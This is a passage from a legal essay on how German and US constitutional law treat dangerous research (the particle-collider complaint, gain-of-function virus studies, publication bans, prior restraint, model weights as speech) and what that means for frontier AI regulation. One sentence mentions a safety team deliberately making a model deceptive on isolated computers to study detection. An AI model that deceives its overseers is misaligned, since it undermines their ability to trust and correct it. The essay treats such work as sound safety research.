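Most physicists saw no danger. It was uncertain whether any black holes would form, and theory predicted that any that did would evaporate at once. Even if that theory was wrong, cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere. According to an estimate on the website of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), it would take about a million such experiments to match the natural collisions on Earth over several billion years. Certain very dense stars also exist, which would be impossible if tiny black holes could destroy them. In a safety report for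 CERN, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) found no risk from black holes or several other hypothetical objects.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Nichtannahmebeschluss* (2010) nevertheless sets a strict standard. The greater the possible harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state must act. Judged by the state of science and technology, it must be practically excluded that a scientific project will cause harm on an "apocalyptic" scale. If there is a comprehensible way in which a catastrophe could happen, and scientists discuss it or at least cannot fully exclude it, the state must take suitable precautions and end any involvement of its own in the risky activity. The Court derived the requirement of practical exclusion from the constitution, whereas in Kalkar it had derived it from a statute.

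The complaint failed before the judges had to apply this standard to the physics. A complainant must first show coherently that a danger exists, and then that the state did nothing or that its measures were obviously useless. To be coherent, a warning must address the counterarguments at an adequate technical level, its assumptions must not contradict the established knowledge of the field, and other people must be able to check the supposed chain of causes independently. General distrust of the laws of physics is not enough, nor is a demand that the state disprove the warning.

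The complainant had relied on ideas such as an "atto-quasar", which by her own account nobody had published or worked out even in outline. The scientists who shared her fear claimed only that nobody had refuted their models, while the majority considered the scenarios refuted. *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world (2010)*, a news report, quotes the Court as finding her "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about". The size of the feared harm did not excuse her from giving one. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, people could stop any research by predicting a large enough catastrophe.

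The judges also took freedom of research into account. They held that the state may accept unavoidable residual risks when it supports research, because large experiments at the limits of knowledge can always produce surprises. The government must exhaust the available sources of knowledge and have experts analyse the risk. Once it has done this responsibly, a court has no standard for replacing the government's judgment with its own.

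This deference is less comfortable if the experts have a stake in the project, and the safety report was written mainly by people who worked at CERN. *Law and the end of the world* (Cartlidge 2010) presents a US lawyer's view that courts must be ready to halt such experiments. Johnson (2009), in a law article on the collider, suggests that a court could do this without judging the physics, by examining whether the people who assessed the risk were biased or careless. Judges deal with such questions every day. German courts could do much the same when they check whether the government has assessed a risk responsibly.

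The decision carries less weight than Kalkar because it came from a chamber of three judges who declined to accept the complaint for a full ruling. They also left open whether Germany must protect people from an international organisation to which it belongs. But the full First Senate took a compatible view of evidence in its March 2021 climate ruling. It held that, under Article 20a, a legislature unsure about the causes of environmental harm must consider reliable indications that the harm could be serious or irreversible.

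### Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm

The complainant's best reply might have been that even a tiny probability is worth acting on when the harm is so large. If the collider had a one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected loss would be eight lives.

The weak point is the probability. If it is one in a million, the expected loss rises to 8,000 lives, almost three times Germany's annual road deaths. If it is one in a trillion, the loss falls to less than a hundredth of a life. These results differ by a factor of a million, and nothing in the complaint helped to choose between them. Someone could also claim, just as baselessly, that stopping the collider had a one-in-a-billion chance of dooming humanity, for instance by preventing a vital discovery. The two expected losses would then cancel out.

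Even when the figures are sound, an experiment whose expected benefit exceeds its expected harm can fail the Court's test. Suppose an experiment had a one in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, but would also lead to a medicine that saves ten million lives. The expected loss is eight million lives, which leaves a net expected gain of two million. The experiment would still fail, because a risk of one in 1,000 is far from practically excluded and the test has no exception for useful experiments.

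Conversely, two activities with the same expected loss can call for different treatment. A laboratory with a yearly chance of one in 100 of an accident that kills 800 people also has an expected loss of eight lives. That is probably a concrete danger, and the authorities could close the laboratory under ordinary police law. They could not treat the collider the same way on the basis of a made-up number.

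A more serious problem is that a safety argument may be wrong. The Oxford researchers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg raised this point about the collider. Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious mistake, and if it does, the true risk is one in 10,000. The overall risk is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the original estimate.

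The Constitutional Court accepted that scientific knowledge is always open to correction but held that the government may rely on knowledge that has held up so far. That was reasonable for the collider because the safety case had several independent parts, so a mistake about the evaporation of black holes would not have affected the evidence from cosmic rays. A safety case with only one part deserves less trust.

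### How frontier AI differs from the collider

The complainant wanted to limit the collider to energies that older machines had already used. A cap on AI training at the size of existing models would apply the same idea, but the case for state action is stronger for AI in several ways.

AI systems more capable than people have never occurred in nature, so AI developers have no equivalent of the cosmic-ray evidence. They also have no established theory that rules out a catastrophe or reliably predicts what a new model will be able to do. Many of the people who warn of disaster are leading experts. CERN's leaders never gave such a warning about their collider, but in 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority.

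Some warnings about AI also describe a causal chain that others can check, such as a model giving an amateur usable instructions for making a dangerous virus. Researchers can test for that ability, and tests before release have already produced some worrying results. These warnings have a good chance of meeting the standard of coherence that the collider complaint failed to meet. If they do, under the Court's reasoning the state must take suitable precautions, even though many experts consider a catastrophe unlikely.

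Other differences make it harder to demand a ban. If the collisions had produced a dangerous black hole, as some feared, nobody could have stopped the disaster afterwards. A trained model does nothing until someone runs it, so the state can require isolated computers, tests and secure storage before anyone puts the model to use. These safeguards protect less if developers let a model act on the internet during training, or if a thief copies the weights.

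Bickenbach's objection about ignorance also applies more strongly to AI. Researchers have to study advanced AI to make it safe, whereas nobody needed the collider to learn how to protect the Earth from black holes. A ban on advanced AI research would therefore stop some of the work that could reduce the danger. A limit on model size is also a less reliable safeguard than a limit on collider energy, because better training methods can make a new model far more capable than an older one of the same size.

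Germany helps to run CERN, so a coherent warning could have obliged it to oppose the experiment. Private companies train most frontier models, and the state can protect people from these models only by restricting the rights of the companies and their researchers. It has more freedom in choosing how to do so than it had with CERN. A resident who asked the Constitutional Court to order a ban would have to show that all milder measures, including the existing EU rules on AI, were wholly inadequate, which is much harder than proving that a risk exists.

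## Experiments that make viruses more dangerous

Some virologists give viruses new abilities, such as spreading through the air, to learn which natural changes would be dangerous. Politicians and journalists usually call this gain-of-function research, although biologists also use the term for many harmless experiments. This research is a close precedent for frontier AI because German lawyers have already debated whether the state may forbid scientists from creating something dangerous in order to study it.

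### The ferret studies

In 2012 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin published studies of the bird flu virus H5N1. People rarely caught this virus, and only after close contact with infected birds or contaminated surroundings, but it often killed those who did. Both teams produced variants that spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use as a rough substitute for people. The German Ethics Council's *Biosecurity* (2014) says the purpose was to find the mutations that could help the virus spread between humans, so that the world would be better prepared if they appeared in nature.

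The dispute began before publication, when a board that advises the US government on biosecurity read the manuscripts and recommended withholding important methods and data to prevent misuse. The World Health Organization held a meeting of experts and, despite misgivings, favoured full publication. Some observers had expected this because the meeting included many flu researchers and few security experts.

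Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) recounts that redacting the papers proved unworkable, so the American board had to choose between full publication and none. The board finally agreed to let revised versions be published. Meanwhile, the Dutch government demanded the export license that Fouchier later challenged in court.

By then, flu researchers had voluntarily stopped such experiments. Their pause lasted from January 2012 to January 2013 and was meant to allow time to discuss how to proceed. It raised no constitutional problem because Article 5(3) of the Basic Law protects researchers against the state, not against their own decisions. The German government then asked the Ethics Council, which advises it and parliament, whether existing laws and codes of conduct were enough.

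### Accident and misuse

A dangerous virus can escape by accident, for instance when a worker is infected without noticing. Someone can also steal it, or use the published findings to make a weapon. Specialists call protection against accidents biosafety and protection against misuse biosecurity. The difference matters in law because researchers can control their own laboratory but have little control over what a stranger does with their results.

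By 2015 nobody had documented the escape of a virus that scientists had made more dangerous. Some scientists attribute a flu strain that began circulating in 1977 to a laboratory accident, but others find the evidence unconvincing. Reviews of laboratory safety suggest that no laboratory can rule out an escape.

The debate became far more heated in 2020, when people asked whether the virus that causes COVID-19 had come from a laboratory in Wuhan. *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation* (Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert, 2024) reports that scientists still considered this very unlikely. In March 2025, after press reports about findings by Germany's foreign intelligence service, the virologists' professional society (GfV) gave no estimate of its own of how likely a laboratory origin was. Its *Statement of the Society of Virology on the current reporting* (2025)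 criticizes considerable gaps in the available information. The constitutional argument does not depend on the virus's origin, since even a natural pandemic shows how much damage an escaped virus could do.

Known cases of deliberate misuse are rare. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist at a US army laboratory, though later reviews questioned parts of its case. Better control of staff and samples might stop such an insider. An outsider with only a scientific paper has a much harder task, because laboratory work takes practical skill that papers do not convey, and turning a virus into a weapon takes further dangerous experiments. However, Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert warn that AI could greatly reduce the effort that malicious projects require.

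### The Ethics Council's proposal

The Ethics Council published its opinion in May 2014. It concluded that training and codes of conduct were useful but not enough, and that Germany needed a statute.

The statute would cover dual-use research of concern, meaning research whose results others could directly misuse to cause serious harm. The Council listed ten kinds of experiment, such as making a dangerous microbe more transmissible or harder to detect. Before starting such research, scientists at universities and companies would have to consult a new commission of life scientists, security experts and people from civil society. The commission would ask whether researchers could answer the same question with a safer method and whether the expected benefit justified the risk.

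A negative vote would not make the experiment illegal, but public and private funders were not to pay for it. Some Council members also wanted a federal authority, such as the Robert Koch Institute, to approve each project. The government would report to the Bundestag every four years on whether the lighter procedure was working or an approval requirement was necessary.

A duty to consult would probably pass the proportionality test easily. The Council estimated that Germany had fewer than ten such projects a year, based on an American review that had found ten in a much larger research system. Few scientists would therefore have to consult the commission, and those who did could still carry out their experiments if they had the money.

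Some members proposed a much stricter rule for experiments that would make a microbe so harmful that its spread outside the laboratory would probably cause a serious epidemic. They would presume that the potential harm of such a project outweighed its benefit, and the commission would have to vote against it unless a "direct, concrete and preponderant benefit" for protecting life and health was probable.

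### Usefulness and the burden of proof

Some German constitutional lawyers objected to asking whether research is useful enough because, like the Constitutional Court in 1978, they did not want protection to depend on expected benefits. They thought a court should weigh the freedom of research against life and health, rather than a project's benefits against its risks. They accepted, however, that helping to protect life counts in a project's favour.

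In other words, usefulness can strengthen a researcher's position, but a lack of it must not count against the researcher. Suppose two laboratories want to make the same virus airborne under the same precautions, one to test a vaccine and the other out of curiosity. Under a pure risk-benefit test, the second laboratory would have almost nothing to justify the risk, whereas the critics would still give its research the full weight of a constitutional freedom. If the risk to life is serious, though, that freedom will probably not outweigh it, and the second laboratory will also have to look for benefits.

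Critics objected more sharply to the presumption against the most dangerous experiments. Its supporters counted a merely possible harm against an experiment but demanded that any benefit be direct and concrete. Basic research can rarely promise such a benefit, because useful knowledge usually builds up over many studies. The presumption also depended on what a microbe would do outside the laboratory and ignored how likely it was to escape. The critics wanted the state to rely on containment first and go further only if evidence showed that containment was inadequate.

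The critics were right about containment, because a presumption that ignores airlocks and filters treats a careful laboratory like a careless one. Their complaint about unequal standards is less convincing. The Constitutional Court has allowed parliament to act on unproven risks, and researchers know more about their experiment than anyone else, so it is reasonable to ask them for evidence. But under the minority's rule, researchers would also lose whenever the evidence was inconclusive, which is normal in a new field. Applicants for a stem cell license carry a similar burden, but in their case the embryo's destruction is certain, while an epidemic is only possible.

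### Review by the scientists themselves

The German Research Foundation, the country's largest research funder, and the Leopoldina academy preferred self-regulation. In 2014 they recommended that research institutions set up their own ethics committees for work that could be misused. Their joint committee, which the Leopoldina dates to 2015, supports and monitors this system.

By 2024 at least 122 such committees were advising more than 300 institutions. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert count at least 124 cases between 2016 and 2023, nine of which ended in a clearly negative vote. They infer that research of serious concern is rare at German institutions.

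It is hard to judge from these figures how well the system works. The 124 cases come from all fields, and not all are dangerous experiments, since they include questions such as whether to cooperate with military partners. Researchers may also have failed to report some projects. On average, each committee dealt with about one case in eight years, which is hardly enough to build up experience. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert note that many institutions have not made the review a permanent process and risk losing the expertise they gain. A central commission like the one the Ethics Council proposed would see every serious case, though it would know each laboratory less well.

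The committees only give advice, and researchers decide for themselves whether to go ahead. The Research Foundation adds some pressure by asking applicants whose projects carry a direct risk of serious misuse to explain the risks and benefits and describe possible precautions. Applicants also have to attach a committee's opinion if their university requires a review.

Stricter self-regulation could also create a constitutional problem. The Research Foundation and the Max Planck Society are legally private, but the state pays for almost all their work. Critics argue that if one of their codes effectively prevents an experiment, a court may have to treat this as a restriction by the state, which would need a basis in statute. Without that requirement, a ministry could use a code of conduct to obtain a restriction that parliament had never approved. The Ethics Council's proposal would have restricted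 research more openly, but on a firmer legal basis.

### Whether the constitution allows a ban

A ban restricts research much more than a duty to consult a commission does. German constitutional lawyers who examined the question after the ferret studies concluded that parliament may impose conditions on such research but may forbid it only in rare cases.

They thought a ban would pass the tests of suitability and necessity. It would help even though it might drive the research to countries with lower safety standards, from which an escaped virus could still reach Germany, and no milder measure would be quite as safe. The outcome therefore depends on the final weighing of interests, as it would for a ban on growing a dangerous bacterium.

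The lawyers drew on the Constitutional Court's 2010 ruling on genetic engineering, which had approved burdens on field trials. The court had examined how carefully parliament balanced the interests, which suggested that it would have rejected a complete ban. If so, a ban on virus research would need to be justified by a greater risk than that of field trials. The lawyers doubted that the risk was greater, because they defined risk as the possible harm multiplied by the chance of spread. A virus can do far more harm than a modified plant, but it is less likely to spread because scientists keep it in a sealed laboratory, whereas a field trial releases the plant on purpose.

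Virus research can also protect life directly, for example by helping to develop vaccines. The right to life in Article 2(2) normally counts against dangerous research, but in such cases it also counts in its favour. The lawyers concluded that parliament may not ban research merely as a precaution if it helps to prepare for pandemics. They left open a different result for projects that create the same risk without helping to protect life.

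If there is a concrete danger, a ban is proportionate in principle but usually unnecessary. Suppose the police learn that a group plans to steal a virus from a particular laboratory. They can guard the building, move the samples or arrest the suspects. Each would deal with the danger more precisely than a ban on a whole field and affect far fewer scientists.

The argument for allowing conditions is solid, but the argument against bans has several weaknesses. One is that the Court's approval of a moderate law does not show that it would have struck down a strict one, since parliament may have restricted research less than the constitution allowed.

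The comparison of risks also assumes too much. If an escaped virus would kill ten million people and a modified plant that was certain to spread would kill one, then by the lawyers' own formula the virus experiment would be less risky only if its chance of causing that pandemic was below one in ten million. Very good containment might keep the chance that low, but someone would have to show that it does, and Undark notes that the risks of such work are hard to calculate.

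The argument about protecting life is stronger, but it must hold for the particular experiment. *More ASM propaganda*, published by Biosafety Now, which campaigns against risky virus research, objects that the 2012 studies did not predict the next pandemic, COVID-19. This is evidence against the more ambitious promises made for such work, but it is little evidence of whether the findings help to monitor bird flu. A court should ask what the dangerous experiment could show that safer methods, such as working with weakened viruses, could not. If a safer method would answer the same question, parliament could probably forbid the dangerous one.

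Waiting for a concrete danger can also leave too little time to act. The police may be able to prevent a theft, but an infected worker without symptoms can pass on the virus before anyone knows about the infection. The strict standard from the particle collider decision could also apply. Most flu viruses could not cause an apocalyptic catastrophe, but if an experiment could create a virus capable of one, and no containment was good enough, the state would have to stop the work without waiting for a concrete danger.

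### A missing statute and a disputed term

By late 2024, Germany still had no statute of the kind the Ethics Council had proposed ten years earlier. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert list the rules that did apply, including the Genetic Engineering Act, the Infection Protection Act and an ordinance on biological substances at work. Unlike the American funding rules, German law on such experiments also binds companies. But these three sets of rules mainly concern accidents and infections. Criminal law, weapons treaties and export controls cover misuse, but none of them requires a general review of what others could do with an experiment's results before the experiment begins. That task largely remained with ethics committees, and the higher education laws of four German states require their involvement.

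In a March 2025 position paper, the virologists' society GfV called gain-of-function work an important part of virology that in most cases does not make viruses more harmful, and described the extensive rules in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. That June, it said in a joint statement with other professional societies that such work must be clearly regulated and strictly monitored (GfV 2025).

The virologist Wain-Hobson replied in *German nonsense* that the society had fallen into a trap by discussing "gain of function" instead of dual-use research of concern. If "gain of function" covers every experiment that gives an organism a new property, most of the work is indeed harmless, but this does not help to judge the few experiments that people worry about.

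A broad term also causes trouble for supporters of a ban. The more severely a German statute restricts a right, the more precisely it must define what it forbids. A ban on all gain-of-function research, as biologists use the term, would stop much safe work and would almost certainly be disproportionate. The minority on the Ethics Council chose a better target, experiments likely to produce a microbe that could cause a serious epidemic.

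### The American route through funding

The United States has restricted this research mainly by withholding money. In October 2014 the government paused new federal funding for experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air. It ended the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review of such projects. A May 2024 policy extended the review to more kinds of research.

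American scientists also argued about the scope of the term "gain-of-function research". Wain-Hobson reports in *Crossing the line* that 15 learned societies, universities and other groups asked Congress in December 2024 to remove the term from spending bills because they feared a blanket ban.

On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy replaced the 2024 one. The order gave officials 120 days to write the new policy, but set no date for the suspension to end automatically. It also cut off funding for such work in China and other countries of concern, and called for a strategy on research that receives no federal money.

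In *Dual use and gain-of-function research*, Giordano and DiEuliis (2025) object that American controls cannot force other countries to follow. German lawyers raised the same doubt about a German ban. The objection is weaker for the United States, which spends more on research than any other country, so it can stop a larger share of the work.

German law might treat a funding pause as a restriction on freedom of research. The state normally has wide discretion over grants, but German universities increasingly depend on outside money for research. Some constitutional lawyers therefore argue that funding conditions can put so much pressure on scientists that the state must justify them like other restrictions.

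For AI, a funding pause would mainly stop university researchers, including those who study safety, because the leading companies pay for their own training runs. Germany's laboratory rules are a better model because they depend on how dangerous the work is, regardless of who pays for it.

### When the experiment creates the danger

The experiments created the airborne variants of H5N1, just as a training run can create a dangerous AI model. The state cannot wait for the result and then decide whether anyone should have produced it, which is a good reason to review such projects in advance. The German ethics committees already do this for AI on a small scale. Members of the joint committee tried out their review questions on a study in which drug-testing software identified thousands of highly toxic molecules within hours.

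The Ethics Council's list would be hard to adapt to AI because it describes experiments mostly by what researchers intend, such as making a microbe more transmissible. AI developers usually aim for general ability, and a model may learn to help with weapons even if nobody intended it. A law that covered only intentionally dangerous training would include some safety experiments and miss most large commercial training runs. An AI law would need a criterion that does not depend on intentions, such as the results of tests during training.

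The argument that research can protect life also supports some AI projects more than others. It applies well to a team that makes a model deceptive on isolated computers to learn how to detect deception. A company that trains a larger model for its next product can say that the model may one day help find new medicines, but this benefit is much less direct than a vaccine study's. If the two projects carried the same risk, parliament could more easily justify a precautionary ban on the company's training run than on the safety experiment.

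## Bans on producing and publishing knowledge

A description of how to make a virus can spread even if airlocks and filters contain the virus itself. To prevent this, a state has to stop scientists from publishing the description or from working it out. German lawyers disagree about how far the state may go, and US law makes publication especially hard to restrict.

### Dangerous acts and dangerous knowledge

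A ban on a risky act forbids something that could hurt people directly, such as growing an airborne virus. A knowledge ban forbids an investigation because of what people might do with the answer, even if the work itself is harmless. A publication ban allows the investigation but stops researchers from telling others what they found.

Suppose a team wants to calculate on a computer which mutations would let a virus spread through the air. Because the team never makes the virus, the state cannot justify a ban by the risk of an accidental release. It would have to argue that someone else might use the list of mutations to make a weapon.

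The harm would then depend on the stranger's decision, and German law normally holds people responsible only for their own conduct. The police can sometimes act against someone who provokes others into causing trouble, but lawyers dispute even that rule. Virologists who publish a paper are much further removed from a later attack, which they neither want nor know about.

### Whether a publication ban is milder

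The German lawyers who argued against bans on virus experiments were more willing to accept publication bans. They agreed that publishing belongs to the core of research freedom, but considered a publication ban less severe than a research ban because the scientists can continue their work, at least for a while.

The state can also adjust a publication ban to the case. It could delay a paper for a year, remove details of the method, or let only vaccine laboratories read the full version. The authors could deposit the manuscript somewhere safe to prove they were first if a competitor published the same result. Given these options, the lawyers thought parliament may allow publication bans even before there is a concrete danger. They doubted a finding would stay secret forever, but even a delay can help.

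Other constitutional lawyers consider publication bans harder to justify than safety rules for experiments. They object that scientists depend on one another's work. Specialists can check a result only if they can read it, and an undetected error can also lead to deaths, for example if health officials watch for the wrong mutation. These lawyers would allow a publication ban only in rare cases, where readers could turn the finding directly into a dangerous technology outside a high-security laboratory. Even then, they would require the state to try delaying publication or limiting readership before imposing a complete ban.

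Preventive restrictions on publishing also require evidence. In 2010 the Constitutional Court considered an order restricting what an offender under supervision could publish and held that mere suspicions cannot justify such a measure. The state should arguably need at least as much evidence to stop a scientist from publishing when the concern is what an unknown reader might do.

Both groups prefer delaying publication or limiting access over complete secrecy, so they differ mainly on how much the state must know before it acts. Requiring evidence is the better position for long bans, because almost any result in virology could help an attacker in some way, and a ban based on that possibility alone could cover almost the whole field. A delay of a few weeks does little harm to a scientist and should require less evidence than several years of secrecy.

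### Forbidding the search

The lawyers who are sceptical of bans on publishing knowledge object even more strongly to bans on producing it. They argue that forbidding people to find something out defeats the purpose of freedom of inquiry. It also requires officials to judge knowledge that does not exist yet, and they cannot reliably predict what research will find.

In a well-known case from 2001, Australian scientists reported that a mousepox virus they had altered killed even mice that normally resist the disease. They had added a gene to the virus while looking for a way to control mice as pests by making them infertile. An official checking the project beforehand for dangerous knowledge would probably have seen only pest control.

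The uses of knowledge are as hard to predict as its content. An authority can list the uses of a centrifuge, which include hospital work and nuclear weapons programmes, but it cannot list the uses of a mathematical idea, because someone in another field may find a new one decades later. The critics conclude that the state could justify a ban on knowledge only if facts showed in advance that the knowledge itself would lead directly to harm, which will hardly ever be possible.

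This argument works well against banning whole topics, but less well when researchers are looking for one specific dangerous thing. If a project's goal is to find the easiest way for an amateur to make smallpox, the danger of success is clear even though nobody knows whether the project will succeed, so a narrow ban on it does not require much foresight.

The same AI law can look like a ban on a risky act or a ban on knowledge, depending on its purpose. For example, a limit on the size of training runs prevents people from learning what larger models can do. If parliament fears that a model could escape or that thieves could copy it, the limit targets a risky act, and the loss of knowledge is a side effect. A court could ask whether the limit would still apply if a laboratory could contain the model perfectly. If it would, parliament probably objects to the knowledge itself and needs a much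 stronger justification.

### The ban on censorship

Article 5(1) of the Basic Law ends with the sentence "There shall be no censorship." German lawyers take this to mean that the state may not require people to submit a work for approval before publishing it. Punishing an unlawful publication afterwards is not censorship in this sense. The rule is absolute, so the state cannot defend censorship by showing that it is proportionate.

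Lawyers disagree about whether the ban on censorship protects scientists, because the ban is in Article 5(1) and freedom of research is in Article 5(3). Those who think it does argue that a right without stated limits should not offer less protection than the rights in Article 5(1), which have them. They add that journals enjoy freedom of the press, so a ministry that vetted scientific articles would be censoring the journals. These arguments are convincing, but the question remains open.

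If the rule does apply, it conflicts with the publication bans that seem most proportionate. Someone has to read a paper before publication to decide whether to delay it or which details to remove. If a state authority does this and can refuse permission, it is acting as a censor. The export license that the Dutch government demanded for the bird flu paper worked in a similar way.

Parliament can avoid this problem with a criminal law that describes the forbidden information precisely. Germany already punishes the disclosure of state secrets, which can include scientific findings that must be kept from foreign powers to protect the country's external security. But a criminal law cannot adapt to each manuscript, and scientists who misjudge what it covers risk prison. Parliament therefore has to choose between a flexible procedure that may be censorship and a rigid prohibition.

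The rule does not bind private journals, which may reject a paper because they find it dangerous. But if a state-funded research organisation required its scientists to get approval before publishing, a court might attribute that requirement to the state. It might do the same with a strict code of conduct.

A government might try to escape the rule by banning the research instead, which would leave no manuscript to censor. Critics of knowledge bans regard this as a way around the constitution.

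### Prior restraint in the United States

The US Constitution does not mention research. Its First Amendment forbids laws that abridge "the freedom of speech", and this protection covers a scientific paper much more clearly than an experiment. The amendment therefore makes it harder for a legislature to restrict a paper about a dangerous experiment than to restrict the experiment itself.

A prior restraint is a government measure that stops speech before it is published. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that let judges shut down scandalous newspapers, though it accepted that a government at war could keep the sailing dates of troop ships out of the press. In 1971 the Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would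 surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Lawyers often treat these words as the test for a prior restraint.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply the test to a law that would classify AI research, allowing the government to declare certain findings secret. Both work for AI safety organisations and favour restricting dangerous AI, but they expect such a law to face great difficulty because courts would presume that a restraint on publishing AI research is unconstitutional. Research in companies might receive weaker protection than research at universities.

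Declaring a finding secret would not by itself stop a journal from printing it. The government had classified the Pentagon Papers, but it still had to ask the courts to stop the newspapers from publishing them, and it lost. The government could instead prosecute people after publication, but as Mark and Scher point out, a trial can reveal more of the secret, which is one reason such prosecutions are rare.

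The government would also need hard evidence of harm. Mark and Scher wrote that no one had demonstrated destruction by AI, whereas everyone knew what a nuclear bomb could do. Even with better evidence about AI, the test also requires the harm to be direct and immediate. A new algorithm may bring a dangerous model closer, but the harm occurs only if someone builds the model and then misuses it or loses control of it.

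### Born secret

The best American precedent for keeping research secret is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It covers all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, and on producing the nuclear material for them. This data is "born secret", meaning secret from the moment someone creates it, without any official decision. The act applies even to professors who have never worked for the government. A 1954 revision let scientists share more of the data with industry to promote nuclear power, and officials have since released a good deal of it.

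Physicists began keeping secrets before the law required it. In 1940, at Leo Szilard's urging, they withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. According to an official history that Mark and Scher quote, German scientists got the measurement wrong and relied instead on heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Withholding the measurement may therefore have made a real difference. The physicists' secrecy was voluntary, like the flu researchers' pause in 2012.

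A 1979 case tested the Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rules against the First Amendment. *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, wanted to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had no access to secret documents and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. At the government's request, a federal court blocked publication. While the magazine's appeal was pending, a newspaper published a letter with similar information. The government then dropped the case, and the article appeared that November.

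*United States v. The Progressive* shows that a judge may stop a publication if the feared harm is great enough. But a trial court decided the case and no higher court reviewed it, so other courts need not follow it. The case also shows that an order against one magazine achieves little once several people can work out the secret for themselves.

Keeping AI research secret would be even harder. Someone who learned how to build a nuclear bomb still needed uranium or plutonium, which governments guard closely, but many companies and universities already have the computer chips needed to use a secret training method. A secrecy law for AI would therefore have to provide more of the protection than nuclear secrecy laws did, even though an employee can leak a training method in an email.

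### Source code and model weights

A scientific paper is clearly speech, but software also makes a machine do something. US courts first faced this question in the 1990s, when export law treated encryption programs as weapons. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle, both in a paper and as source code, the text that programmers write and read. The government told him he needed a license.

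In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *Bernstein* that Daniel Bernstein's encryption source code was speech and that the rule requiring a license to export it was a prior restraint. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court could issue a new decision. *Bernstein* is therefore not binding, though lawyers still cite its reasoning.

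In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court sided with a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online for a course. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it added that judges should consider what a program can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. In 2001 a third appeals court relied on this distinction between what code expresses and what it does when it upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs.

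Mark and Scher conclude from these cases that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. Engineers write training algorithms in ordinary programming languages, discuss them with colleagues and teach them at universities. Weights are numbers produced by a computation, and nobody discusses trillions of them one by one. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the version of a program that a machine executes, and they read *Bernstein* as leaving object code unprotected. An analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, also argues that weights, unlike source code, serve only as instructions for machines.

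The comparison with object code is not decisive. Nobody can read the numbers in a digital music file either, but the First Amendment protects the music. In 2011 the Supreme Court also treated the sale of data about doctors' prescriptions as speech, which strengthens the argument that publishing a file of numbers is protected. The best answer to both points is that a model produces sentences its developers have never seen, whereas a music file reproduces something a person chose to express.

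Some lawyers think that developers do express something through those sentences. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that companies make editorial choices when they select training data and limit a model's answers, and that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, relies on a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court treated custom wedding websites as "pure speech" even though they were a commercial product. Özden points out that Anthropic's employees write a constitution of values and train the company's Claude models to follow it.

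These arguments about what a model writes also matter for its weights. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, so a government cannot avoid the First Amendment by restricting the tools of speech. A law against models that express certain opinions would almost certainly fail, even if it mentioned only weights. Courts would be much more likely to uphold a law against models that can break into computers, because it targets what the model can do.

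### Court rulings of 2025 and 2026

American courts have so far avoided a general answer. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company over her son's death. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the lawsuit continue and said she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech, according to *Is AI Chatbot Output Protected Speech Under the First Amendment?*. Her wording left room for a different ruling once the court knew more about how the chatbot worked.

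A ruling about guns may matter more for model weights. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, sued New Jersey over its restrictions on files for 3D-printing firearms. On 12 February 2026 another federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, ruled against the company because it had provided too little information about its code, as Bloomberg Law's *NJ Ghost Gun Design Ban Upheld in Coding-as-Speech Case* (2026) reports. The court accepted that code can be speech, but not that these files were protected simply because they were code.

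An AI developer who wanted to release model weights would have to explain what they express and to whom. A university group could argue that other scientists need the weights to check its results. A company that released them mainly to attract customers would have a weaker argument, at least if the court looked for an exchange of ideas like the one in *Bernstein*.

Other lawsuits concern laws that require companies to disclose information. The AI company xAI has challenged one such law on First Amendment grounds, and a trial court refused to block it while the case continues. The Knight First Amendment Institute urges the Ninth Circuit to uphold that refusal in *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*. But Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that such laws may also violate the First Amendment, which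 limits the state's power to make people speak. A duty to report dangers is still easier to defend than a ban on discussing them, because it adds to what the public knows.

### Licensing the release of a model

Mark and Scher think a license for releasing models would survive a constitutional challenge more easily than a law classifying research. The license would apply whether a developer published the weights or kept them and let customers use the model over the internet. Courts have allowed the state to license even protected speech under certain conditions, some of which come from a 1965 case about a film censorship board. The law must set clear criteria, and the licensing authority must decide quickly. An applicant must be able to go to court, where the government has to justify a refusal.

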